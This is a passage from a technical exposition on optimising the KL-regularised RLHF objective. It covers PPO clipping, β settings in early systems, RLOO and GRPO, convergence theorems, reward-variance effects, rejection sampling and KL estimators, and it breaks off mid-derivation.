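| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises its probability |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raises its probability |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | Lowers its probability |
| −2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers its probability |

A good token stops contributing to the gradient once it has become more than 20% more likely, and a bad token once it has become more than 20% less likely. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, as in the first and last rows, the gradient remains and pushes it back. Without the minimum, clipping would remove the gradient in those two cases as well.

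A complete PPO run looks like this:

```
π ← π_ref;  V ← initial critic
repeat until the budget runs out:
    π_old ← π
    sample prompts x, and responses y from π_old
    for each response:
        u[t] ← −β · log(π_old(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t))  for every token
        u[last] ← u[last] + r(x, y)
        A ← 0
        for t from last down to first:
            δ ← u[t] + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)     (V = 0 after the end)
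            A ← δ + λ · A
            adv[t] ← A
            target[t] ← A + V(s_t)
    for each epoch, for each minibatch:
        ρ ← π(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t)
        take a gradient step to increase
            mean of min(ρ · adv, clip(ρ, 1−ε_clip, 1+ε_clip) · adv)
        take a gradient step to reduce
            mean of (V(s_t) − target)²
```

This version sets γ to 1 and leaves out many details. For example, implementations often normalise the advantages to have mean zero and variance one. In *AlpacaFarm*, a framework for testing such methods, Dubois and colleagues (2023) found that normalising each small minibatch separately made training unstable, so they normalised once across the whole batch.

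The original evidence for clipping came from simulated robots, not language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested several versions of the surrogate on seven control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best alternative, an adaptive penalty on the divergence from π_old, averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39 because of a very low score on one task.

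### Why clipping does not bound the movement

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximised the same surrogate subject to an explicit limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), clipping approximates such a limit without TRPO's computationally demanding second-order calculations. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the aim of clipping more modestly, as removing the strong incentive to move the policy away from the old one.

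Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio outside the clipping range, but it does not limit how far the ratio can move. At the first step on each batch, every ratio equals one, so clipping has no effect, and a large enough learning rate could take a ratio from 1 to 3 in that step. If the token has a positive advantage, its term in the surrogate is flat at a ratio of 3, so the term does not bring the ratio back down. Because the weights are shared, updates to other tokens' probabilities can also increase this ratio further.

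Clipping may never take effect in some training runs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a batch size and a minibatch size of 64 responses. With these settings, a single pass over a batch is one gradient step, and clipping has no effect on that step because all the ratios are one.

Even if every ratio stayed within the interval, the policy could change greatly. In a 500-token response, a ratio of 1.2 at every token would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 4 × 10³⁹. The interval also restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to certainty without reaching a ratio of 1.2, whereas a token with a probability of 0.001 reaches that ratio when its probability is only 0.0012. If its ratio never exceeded 1.2, the rare token would need at least 35 batches to reach a probability of one half. Clipping can therefore slow the approach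 to a Gibbs policy that strongly favours something the reference policy rarely produces.

### The previous policy and the reference policy

PPO with a KL penalty compares the current policy with two others. π_old is the policy that generated the current batch, and it changes at every iteration. π_ref is the reference policy, which normally stays fixed throughout training. Clipping restrains movement away from π_old, and the KL term penalises divergence from π_ref.

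Both appear in a variant of PPO that uses a penalty instead of clipping. In the notation used here, with η for the weight on the previous policy, Brown and colleagues give its objective as the average of

ρ_t Â_t − η·KL(π_old‖π_θ) − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

Changing β changes the Gibbs policy that training is supposed to reach, while η and ε_clip affect only the path training takes towards it. At the start of every iteration π_θ equals π_old, so the η term and its gradient are zero. Clipping also has no effect at that point, because all the ratios are one. If the advantages are exact, a policy at which the gradient of J_β is zero therefore remains unchanged, whatever the values of η and ε_clip.

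The notation is also confusing, because β refers to two different coefficients. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues use it for the weight on the divergence from the previous policy. Their adaptive version halves β after an update that moves the policy much less than intended, and doubles it after one that moves the policy much more. Ziegler and colleagues also adapted β, but theirs is the weight on the divergence from the reference, so adapting it changes the objective.

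Restraining each step does not stop the policy from drifting far from π_ref over hundreds of iterations. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason for adding a KL penalty, but removing the penalty did not lower the win rate in their experiments. They trained LLaMA 7B using low-rank adaptation, which adjusted only about 0.2% as many parameters as the model contains. Automated judges preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model 48.2% of the time without the penalty and 46.7% with the standard one. Sun and colleagues suspect that low-rank adaptation kept the model near its starting point, but they lacked the hardware to test this by training all the weights. Because they measured win rate rather than J_β, the result does not show how well PPO solved the regularised problem.

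### Settings in the early systems

Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO for two million responses in each of their main experiments, making four passes over every batch with one gradient step per pass. For summaries they fixed β, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks they chose a target divergence instead, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, and adjusted β after each batch:

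e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2), then β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

This rule changes β by at most 2% per batch, so doubling β takes about 35 batches. If training converges with a steady β, it solves the regularised problem for that final β rather than for a value chosen in advance.

The reason for the controller is that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. J_β has only one maximiser, so runs that reached it with the same reward model would have ended at the same distance. At least some of these runs therefore stopped short of the optimum, unless their reward models differed.

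Adapting β can also make a training curve misleading. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run on a model with 125 million parameters that started at β = 0.05 and used an adaptive controller. The reward began to fall partway through, which the paper attributes to the KL term growing until it dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but with a much larger divergence. A fall in reward while β is rising does not necessarily mean that PPO is failing to optimise, because the optimum for a larger β has a lower reward.

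OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used far fewer updates. They trained on 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, with β = 0.02, ε_clip = 0.2 and no discounting. Each batch of 512 was split into eight minibatches for a single pass. The critic started as a copy of the reward model. The numbers of batches and steps in this table follow from the published settings:

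| Run | β | Responses per batch | Batches | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | Adaptive | 1,024 | About 1,950 | About 7,800 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 or 0.03 | 512 | About 3,900 | About 15,600 |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | 512 | 500 | 4,000 |

The values of β are not directly comparable, because β sets how much reward is deducted per unit of KL divergence, and reward models differ in scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised rewards to have variance one under the reference model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues only shifted theirs so that human-written responses scored zero on average. The objective for the main InstructGPT models also included a term that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text, so the Gibbs policy is no longer the exact solution.

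None of these runs used a known ε_opt as its stopping criterion. Ziegler and colleagues trained for a fixed number of responses, the same number that left a significant gap in their small test problem. Ouyang and colleagues compared several learning rates and kept the checkpoints that human raters scored highest. They had chosen β similarly, finding that values of 0 and 2 gave poor ratings and values around 0.01 to 0.02 gave the best. They found no benefit in training their smallest model beyond 256,000 responses, but they judged this by output quality, not by the value of the objective.

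Later open recipes stopped even earlier. Dubois and colleagues ran AlpacaFarm's PPO for 390 batches and found that performance usually peaked very early. They selected the released checkpoint by simulated win rate, and Sun and colleagues report that it had trained for only 20 batches. Dubois and colleagues also say that a suitable β depends on the early-stopping rule. If every run reached the optimum, the final policy would depend on β but not on the stopping rule, so the rule would not affect which β is suitable. Stopping after 20 batches limits the policy's distance from the reference, as β does, and J_β may be well below its maximum.

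*Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a fixed β of 0.05, but lowered it to 0.0325 for 70-billion-parameter reward models. The reduction did not help with smaller reward models. The paper attributes this difference to better reward models being harder to exploit, which lets the policy safely move further from the reference.

### RLOO and GRPO

PPO's critic takes up a lot of memory and can also be inaccurate. A standard run keeps the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic in memory, along with the data needed to update the policy and the critic. Sun and colleagues report that the AlpacaFarm software needed eight 80 GB GPUs to train all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model. Two related methods replace the critic by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards.

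REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) takes its name from REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. It samples k responses and uses the average of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each one:

A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j,

where R_i is the penalised reward. The baseline for a response doesn't depend on that response, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased. Brown and colleagues class RLOO as a whole-response method, because it treats the complete response as one action.

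Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses within a group, but divides by the spread of their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation).

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. It keeps PPO's clipped surrogate, but its original form subtracts the KL penalty from the surrogate instead of including it in the reward.

If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 1, and the KL penalty is ignored, RLOO gives them advantages of 0, −1.33, 1.33 and 0. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which is 0.71, and gives 0, −1.41, 1.41 and 0. If all four rewards were ten times smaller, RLOO's advantages would also be ten times smaller, but GRPO's would not change.

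This rescaling affects which problem GRPO solves. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt. Dividing the reward's contribution to the gradient by σ, while leaving the penalty alone, gives a gradient proportional to

∇E[r] − βσ ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

The effective weight on the penalty is therefore βσ, which differs between prompts and changes during training as the spread of rewards changes. When a prompt's responses receive similar rewards, the penalty is weak compared with the differences in reward. So even with exact gradients, GRPO would not generally reach the Gibbs policy for the stated β. RLOO avoids this problem because its average gradient equals the gradient of J_β.

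Neither method uses a critic, so neither has the bias that an inaccurate critic causes. However, their advantage estimates are coarser, because a good sentence in a bad response gets the same advantage as the rest of the response. Both methods also get no reward signal from a group in which every response scores the same.

### Current use

PPO remains the standard reference point in RLHF research. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still widely used and regarded as the canonical algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls it one of the most widely adopted methods and describes it as a practical way to approximately solve the KL-regularised problem. These are academic accounts and do not establish whether a particular developer now uses PPO, RLOO or GRPO for preference training.

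Lambert reports that many recent recipes omit the KL penalty. Those recipes are for reasoning and tool use, so they do not show that developers have also dropped the penalty when training on human preferences. Removing it requires little change to the algorithm. Setting β to zero removes the per-token penalties, and π_ref no longer needs to be kept in memory. Clipping still discourages large moves away from π_old.

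## What is proved about convergence, and when the problem is hard

J_β is easy to maximise if you can list every response and store a probability for each. The mirror descent update then approaches the Gibbs policy at a constant rate. Theorems about policy gradients and PPO establish parts of this result, but under assumptions that language-model training mostly violates. On some problems, every sampling-based method is slow.

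### An idealised solver

At step t, mirror descent replaces J_β with its linear approximation around the current policy π_t. It then picks the policy that maximises this approximation minus (1/η)·KL(π‖π_t), a penalty for moving away from π_t, where η is the step size. Up to a constant, the derivative of J_β with respect to π(y) is the penalised reward r(y) − β log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)]. Each step is therefore another KL-regularised problem, with the penalised reward in place of r, π_t as the reference and 1/η as the penalty weight. Its solution is

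π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η{r(y) − β log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)]}).

Writing α = ηβ and collecting the powers of π_t gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^{1−α} · (π_ref · e^{r/β})^α.

The expression in brackets is the Gibbs policy π* before normalisation, so for α between 0 and 1 each step is a weighted geometric average of π_t and π*. Let e_t(y) = log[π_t(y)/π*(y)] be the error in the log-probability of a response. Taking logarithms of the update gives

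e_{t+1}(y) = (1−α)·e_t(y) + constant.

The constant is the same for every response, so the difference in error between any two responses is multiplied by exactly 1−α at each step. With α = 0.1, a hundredfold reduction takes 44 steps, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097.

The optimality gap falls faster still. Let D_t be the largest difference in error between two responses. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, implies that KL(π_t‖π*) ≤ D_t²/8, so the gap is at most βD_t²/8. A run that starts at π_ref has D_0 equal to the range of the rewards divided by β, and therefore

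J_β(π*) − J_β(π_t) ≤ (1−α)^{2t} · (range of r)² / (8β).

In the three-response example, with α = 0.1, the gap falls from 0.482 to 0.071 after 10 steps and to about 0.00005 after 44.

If a run starts at π_ref, the policy after t steps is exactly the Gibbs policy for a larger penalty coefficient, β/(1 − (1−α)^t), so stopping this solver early has the same effect as raising β. In the example, the policy after 10 steps is the exact solution for β ≈ 0.77 instead of 0.5.

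The original difficulty remains. Setting α = 1 reaches π* in one step, but that step is just the formula for the Gibbs policy, and smaller steps also require a partition function that sums over every response. The derivation also assumes exact rewards and a policy that can take any form. Zhang shows that separate mirror-descent steps at each token, based on the current policy's advantages, multiply to give the whole-response step only when the accumulated token-level normalisers are the same for every response.

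Bounded errors in the rewards do not accumulate over steps. If the penalised rewards are wrong by at most ξ at every step, then D_{t+1} ≤ (1−α)D_t + 2ηξ, so D_t eventually settles at or below 2ξ/β, which limits the gap to ξ²/(2β). With ξ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that limit is 0.1. However, ξ has to bound the error on every response, including those the policy never samples.

### Gradients on a softmax policy

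Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's weights, not the probabilities directly. The simplest case to analyse is a tabular softmax policy, which has one adjustable number (a logit) for every response. Even in this case J_β is not concave in the logits, so a convergence proof must rule out points where the gradient is small but J_β is still far below its maximum.

The usual tool is a Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the gap in terms of the length of the gradient. One version takes a few lines. The gradient for each logit is π(y)A(y), where A(y), the advantage, equals −β times the error e(y) minus its average. Let π_min be the smallest probability of any response. The responses with the largest and smallest errors alone contribute at least π_min²β²D²/2 to the squared length of the gradient. Since D² is at least 8·KL(π‖π*),

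‖∇J_β(π)‖² ≥ 4β · π_min² · [J_β(π*) − J_β(π)].

So when the gradient is zero, the gap is also zero. If the steps are very small, the gap shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least 4βπ_min², provided π_min stays above some positive constant throughout. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) proves an inequality of this type for a broader family of regularised policies, if the reference policy gives every action at least some fixed positive probability. Mei and colleagues (2020) proved exponential convergence for tabular softmax policies with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

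The constant makes the guarantee useless for text. The early OpenAI experiments had about 10¹¹³ possible responses, so π_min can be at most about 10⁻¹¹³. At β = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is at most about 10⁻²²⁶. Real training may be far faster, but the theorem does not imply that it will be.

With the natural policy gradient, the convergence rate no longer depends on π_min. The method rescales the gradient so that step size is measured by the change in the distribution rather than in the weights. For a tabular softmax policy, its update is exactly the mirror-descent step above. Cen and colleagues (2020) proved fast convergence for this method with entropy regularisation in problems with many successive decisions, and Lan (2023) analysed policy mirror descent with more general regularisers.

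*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out that the fast rates in this literature require exact gradients, unbiased gradients, or value estimates with uniformly bounded error. Lan's conditions, for example, include an unbiased value estimator and a bound on its largest error. A critic trained on sampled text is normally biased, and nobody can check its largest error over all possible prefixes.

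The natural policy gradient is also hard to use in practice because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*). For a model with seven billion parameters, that matrix has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries.

Nika and colleagues replace a table of logits with policies that are log-linear in a set of features. Their update multiplies the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of a matrix built from those features. After t steps, the gap on the learned reward is at most of order exp(−(t−1))/β. At β = 0.1, ignoring constants, this bound falls below 0.01 after eight steps.

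The theorem requires the feature matrix to have full column rank. The matrix has one column for every pair of a sampled prompt and a possible response, so there must be at least as many features as pairs. This makes the policy as flexible as a lookup table. Nika and colleagues consider the assumption unrestrictive because one can always construct features that satisfy it. This works in a small finite problem, but with 10¹¹³ possible responses per prompt nobody could store the features. The rates also suggest that fitting the reward model is slow, whereas developers regard policy optimisation as the computationally demanding part. Reward fitting contributes a term of order (1 − 1/n)^t, so with n = 10,000 comparisons it takes about 46,000 steps to shrink that term a hundredfold.

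### Theorems about PPO

Proofs about clipped PPO must also handle a non-smooth surrogate, data reused after the policy has changed, and a critic trained at the same time. Most establish stationarity, meaning that the gradient becomes small at some point in the run or on average over it. This is much weaker than a global guarantee that the policy's value approaches the maximum.

In the three-response example, suppose a softmax policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001. Its gap is 1.01, more than twice that of the reference policy, but its gradient has a length of only 0.0013. The policy would therefore meet the guarantee of a stationarity theorem with an error tolerance of that size.

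Global guarantees exist for variants of PPO. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) credits work from 2019 with a guarantee for a neural version of PPO that uses an adaptive KL penalty instead of clipping, and gives what it describes as the first for a clipped variant. When the policy is a table of probabilities, the paper proves convergence in the limit but gives no rate. With neural networks, it proves that the best of the first T policies has an error of order 1/√T, but does not identify which policy that is. The algorithm also differs from standard PPO because it computes an improved policy by mirror descent and then fits a network to it.

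*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a global guarantee for clipped PPO with softmax policies that are linear in fixed features, and bounds the samples and gradient steps needed. The proof starts with PPO without clipping and shows that, with high probability, KL regularisation keeps the policy close to its current target and the importance ratios below a constant. With suitable settings, clipping then never changes an update, so the two algorithms produce the same sequence of policies and the guarantee comes entirely from the regularisation.

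Results for general policy classes prove convergence only to a stationary point. Jin and colleagues (2023) analysed the clipped surrogate with several updates per batch, and left the bias from sampling and from inaccurate advantages as a separate term in their bound. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, also account for the reshuffling of stored data between passes. They treat PPO as ordinary policy-gradient ascent with extra steps that need no new samples, and prove that the bias of these steps is at most a constant times the distance the weights have moved since sampling.

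These extra steps help when the learning rate is too small, because they make up for some of the lost movement, but they can slow convergence when it is already well chosen. In the full stochastic theorem, more batches reduce one error term, but others remain. The term for inaccurate advantages grows with the square of the response length. Döring and colleagues assume a critic with uniformly bounded bias, clip symmetrically regardless of the sign of the advantage, and leave out the KL penalty. They describe the constants as huge and present the theorem as a guide to structure, not to practical settings.

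*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the critic's learning. Each change in the policy changes the values the critic is trained to predict. The paper's theorem bounds the average squared gradient together with the critic's distance from this moving target. With suitable settings, both fall as T^(−2/5) after T updates. The number of fresh responses needed for an error of ε grows as ε^(−7/2), so halving the error takes about eleven times as many responses.

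Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for language models or are impossible to check:

- Every relevant action has at least a fixed probability p_min under every policy. With 50,257 tokens, p_min cannot exceed 0.00002, and one term of the bound contains 1/p_min², which is at least 2.5 billion.
- In the main theorem, the batch must be large compared with the number of possible complete responses before the error from reusing data becomes small. An alternative version removes this requirement but needs a critic with a separate entry for every state. In text generation every prefix is a state, so the number of entries grows exponentially with length.
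- The critic can represent the true values exactly, and training keeps it in a region where its loss is well behaved.
- The reward function is fixed. PPO's per-token KL penalty changes whenever the policy does.

Su and colleagues say that the guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO. They present their experiments, which use problems with two and eight steps, as checks on individual mechanisms rather than on the predicted rate.

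A small gradient is not enough for a theorem that needs a value of ε_opt. Showing that a small gradient implies a small gap requires something like the Łojasiewicz inequality, and the only constant derived above for that inequality is far too small to be useful.

### Rewards that make the objective flat

Training can be slow even when gradients are exact. Razin and colleagues trace this partly to reward variance, which is how much scores differ among the responses the current policy tends to give.

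For a tabular softmax policy, the gradient of expected reward has entries π(y)[r(y) − average reward]. Because π(y)² is never larger than π(y), the squared length of the gradient is at most the variance of the reward. The KL penalty's gradient is zero at the start of training, when the policy equals π_ref. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to every likely response therefore produces a tiny gradient, even if it ranks the responses perfectly.

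A small initial gradient could in principle grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. Their main theorem covers any model that generates text token by token through a softmax, under gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent with very small steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of order

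(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound on the time is ten times larger. The bound also applies to the true reward, because it limits how far the weights can move.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that, for tabular policies, a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good response and misranks nearly everything else. Training with it takes time of order one over the initial probability of that response. They also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy, because two policies may spread their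 probability over different responses.

To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs from the initial policy's responses and from an existing dataset. A sixth kept the true reward's rankings but compressed the differences between scores. All scores were on a common scale.

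| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True rankings, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

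After one pass over the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the increase in the true reward. Training with the compressed reward model was much slower than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on some learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training that advantage disappeared, and the true reward levelled off sooner or sometimes fell.

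These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They acknowledge that accuracy is not always negatively related to progress. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every initial policy. But that model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

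The main experiments used RLOO instead of PPO, and others used GRPO. GRPO rescales rewards, so its average update is not the gradient analysed in the theorem. All the experiments measured reward rather than the gap in J_β.

The gap can be small even where the objective is flat. If all rewards vary little compared with β, the gap at π_ref is about the reward variance divided by 2β, and the Gibbs policy is close to π_ref. Flatness is harmful when the common responses score alike and a rare one scores much higher. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has a reward of 2 but a reference probability of one in a million, while every other response has a reward of 0. The reward variance is only 0.000004, but the Gibbs policy gives that response 99.8% of the probability, and the gap at π_ref is 0.62.

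### When good responses are rare

In that example, even the exact gradient has only a small component towards the good response. If p is that response's probability, p initially grows at a rate of roughly p², so reaching a substantial probability from a starting value p₀ takes time of order 1/p₀. With sampled gradients, the policy also has to sample the response first. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses a setting in which each prompt has one correct response with a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The update there is zero unless the policy samples the correct response.

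If a response has a one-in-a-million probability, it takes about 693,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing it, whereas InstructGPT's training used about eight responses per prompt. Unlike with a tabular policy, training a neural network on one prompt can make a similar response more likely on another. This can help only if good responses to some prompts are common enough to sample.

If a response has probability p under π_ref and its reward exceeds every other response's by Δ, it gets at least half of the Gibbs policy's probability once Δ exceeds roughly β log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million response, that threshold is 1.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.28 at β = 0.02. Lowering β therefore makes the optimal policy put more probability on high-reward responses that π_ref almost never produces.

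In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study softmax policies that are linear in fixed features, and algorithms that can use the base model only by sampling from it. They prove that when the base model covers near-optimal responses poorly, every such algorithm must run for a long time, even though learning may still need few reward labels. They also give an algorithm that is efficient when coverage is good.

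A problem can need little data and still be hard to compute, because rewards can generalise to responses that nobody has sampled. Zhao and colleagues' coverage coefficient compares how much two candidate rewards can disagree on any single response with how much they disagree on average under π_ref. If the reward is linear in d features, a suitable reference policy makes the square of this coefficient of order d, however many responses there are. Comparisons between ordinary responses can then show that an unseen response would score highly. The solver still has to generate that response, and knowing the weights of the reward function does not give it a fast way to find the text that maximises the reward.

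The lower bound is a worst-case result for one class of policies and one kind of access. PPO uses the network's weights and gradients as well as its samples, so the theorem does not directly bound how long PPO must take on a given model. Foster and colleagues also show that under stronger assumptions an algorithm can explore in stages, so that its running time depends on coverage at each stage instead of the complete response.

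### The cost of sampling exactly

Like Xiong and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues assume an oracle for the Gibbs policy, which they say rejection sampling can approximate efficiently. With this oracle, they show that the number of samples needed for a gap of ε in the regularised objective grows as 1/ε when ε is small, rather than 1/ε². The solver then has to be more accurate, because the statistical part of the gap falls as 1/n and ε_opt must fall as fast to avoid exceeding it.

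How efficient rejection sampling is depends on β and on π_ref. Averaging its acceptance probability, exp((r − r_max)/β), over π_ref gives Z·exp(−r_max/β), so the expected number of draws per accepted response is

exp(r_max/β) / Z.

In the three-response example this is 54.6/5.28, or about 10.3. The number can never exceed exp(range of r/β), because Z is at least exp(r_min/β). Nor can it exceed one over the reference probability of the best response, because that response alone contributes π_ref(y)·exp(r_max/β) to Z. The second limit is 20 in the example, whatever the value of β:

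| β | Expected draws | Limit from the reward range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 54.6 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 485 million |

With only three responses, coverage keeps the number of draws low. For a real prompt, the best response may have such a small reference probability that coverage gives no useful limit, and the number of draws can then grow exponentially in the reward range divided by β. If nearly every response scores one point below the best, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the number of draws from about 22,000 to about 5 × 10²¹. The method also requires r_max, which is usually unknown. Guessing too low makes the samples inexact, while guessing too high by 0.2 at β = 0.05 means each sample takes 55 times as many draws.

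These worst cases depend on how reward is spread across responses as well as on its range. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million response has a reward of 2 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling needs about 998,000 draws. In a second example with the same β, a response consists of 20 choices, π_ref makes each one correctly half the time, and each correct choice adds 0.1 to the reward. The best response still has a reward of 2 and a reference probability of about one in a million, and the lowest reward is still 0. Rejection sampling now needs only about 2,000 draws, and the reward variance is 0.05 instead of 0.000004. A policy gradient can improve all 20 choices at once from ordinary samples, even if the best response is never sampled.

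## How the KL penalty is computed, and which objective results

A convergence theorem applies to the objective whose gradients the algorithm follows. Some widely used code computes the KL penalty in a way that makes this objective different from J_β. Training can then converge fully without reaching π*, and further training would not bring the policy closer to it.

### Three estimators of one divergence

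Training code cannot sum over all responses, so it estimates KL(π_θ‖π_ref) from sampled ones. Let ℓ(y) = log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] be the log-ratio of a response. In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman compared three estimators, which people still call by the names he used:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

Averaging k1 over samples from π_θ gives the divergence by definition, but the estimate is noisy because individual values of k1 can be negative, even though the divergence never is. k3 adds e^(−ℓ) − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero because e^(−ℓ) is π_ref/π_θ and the probabilities under π_ref sum to one, so k3 still has the correct average, and none of its values are negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average is close to the divergence only when the two policies are similar.

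For the imperfect policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in the three-response example, k1 and k3 both average 0.552 nats and k2 averages 0.579. The standard deviation of a single value is 0.92 for k1 and 0.37 for k3. k3 therefore looks like the best choice here, and GRPO uses it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3 is not always less noisy than k1, since its variance can be infinite when the two distributions have very different tails. Their main objection is that training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an accurate estimator of the divergence can have a useless gradient.

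### In the reward or as a loss

Code can include a KL estimator in the reward or in the loss. PPO with per-token penalties includes k1 in the reward as a constant, without differentiating through it. GRPO adds β times k3 to the loss and differentiates through it.

The full gradient of an estimator's average has two parts, by the product rule:

∇E_{y∼π_θ}[k] = E[k ∇log π_θ] + E[∇k].

Placing the KL estimator k in the reward supplies the part of the gradient that comes from the weights' effect on which responses the policy samples. Using k as a loss leaves out that effect and supplies only the remaining part. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that adding k in both places recovers the full gradient, provided that the current policy generated the samples.

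Used as losses, the estimators have derivatives with respect to log π_θ of 1, ℓ and 1 − e^(−ℓ). Multiplying each by ∇log π_θ and averaging over the policy's own samples gives

- k1: E[∇log π_θ] = 0
- k2: E[ℓ ∇log π_θ] = ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref)
- k3: E[(1 − π_ref/π_θ) ∇log π_θ] = −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ)

The first result holds because probabilities always sum to one, and the second is the penalty's part of the policy gradient derived earlier. In the third, the 1 contributes nothing for the same reason as k1, and the remaining term is an average over π_ref instead of π_θ. That makes it the gradient of the forward KL, the divergence with its arguments swapped. (The divergence in J_β is the reverse KL.)

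| Estimator | Average gradient in the reward | Average gradient as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref), correct | Zero |
| k2 | Not the gradient of either KL | ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref), correct |
| k3 | ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ) | ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ) |

k1 as a loss does not even involve the reference policy, so on average it is the same as having no penalty. It still adds noise to every update. If the samples come from an older policy π_old, the average is no longer zero, and the term lowers the probability of whatever π_old generated.

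k3 in the reward is worse. Its gradient belongs to the objective E[r] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) + β KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which has no maximum, because the last term grows without limit as the probability of any reference response approaches zero. Suppose the policy samples a response that has become much less likely than it was under the reference. k3 is large and positive there, so the response receives a large penalty, and training makes it less likely still.

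k3 as a loss does pull the policy towards the reference, but with different force. If a response is 1,000 times more likely than under the reference, the correct coefficient on its gradient is 6.9 and k3's is 0.999. If it is 1,000 times less likely, the coefficients are −6.9 and −999. Liu and colleagues describe k3 as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty, accurate only while the two policies are close. They show that the variance of its coefficient equals the χ² divergence of π_ref from π_θ, which can be enormous.

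### Where k3 as a loss ends up

With exact gradients, using k3 as a loss maximises E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π). This objective is concave and a Lagrange multiplier λ again gives the solution. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, and so

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

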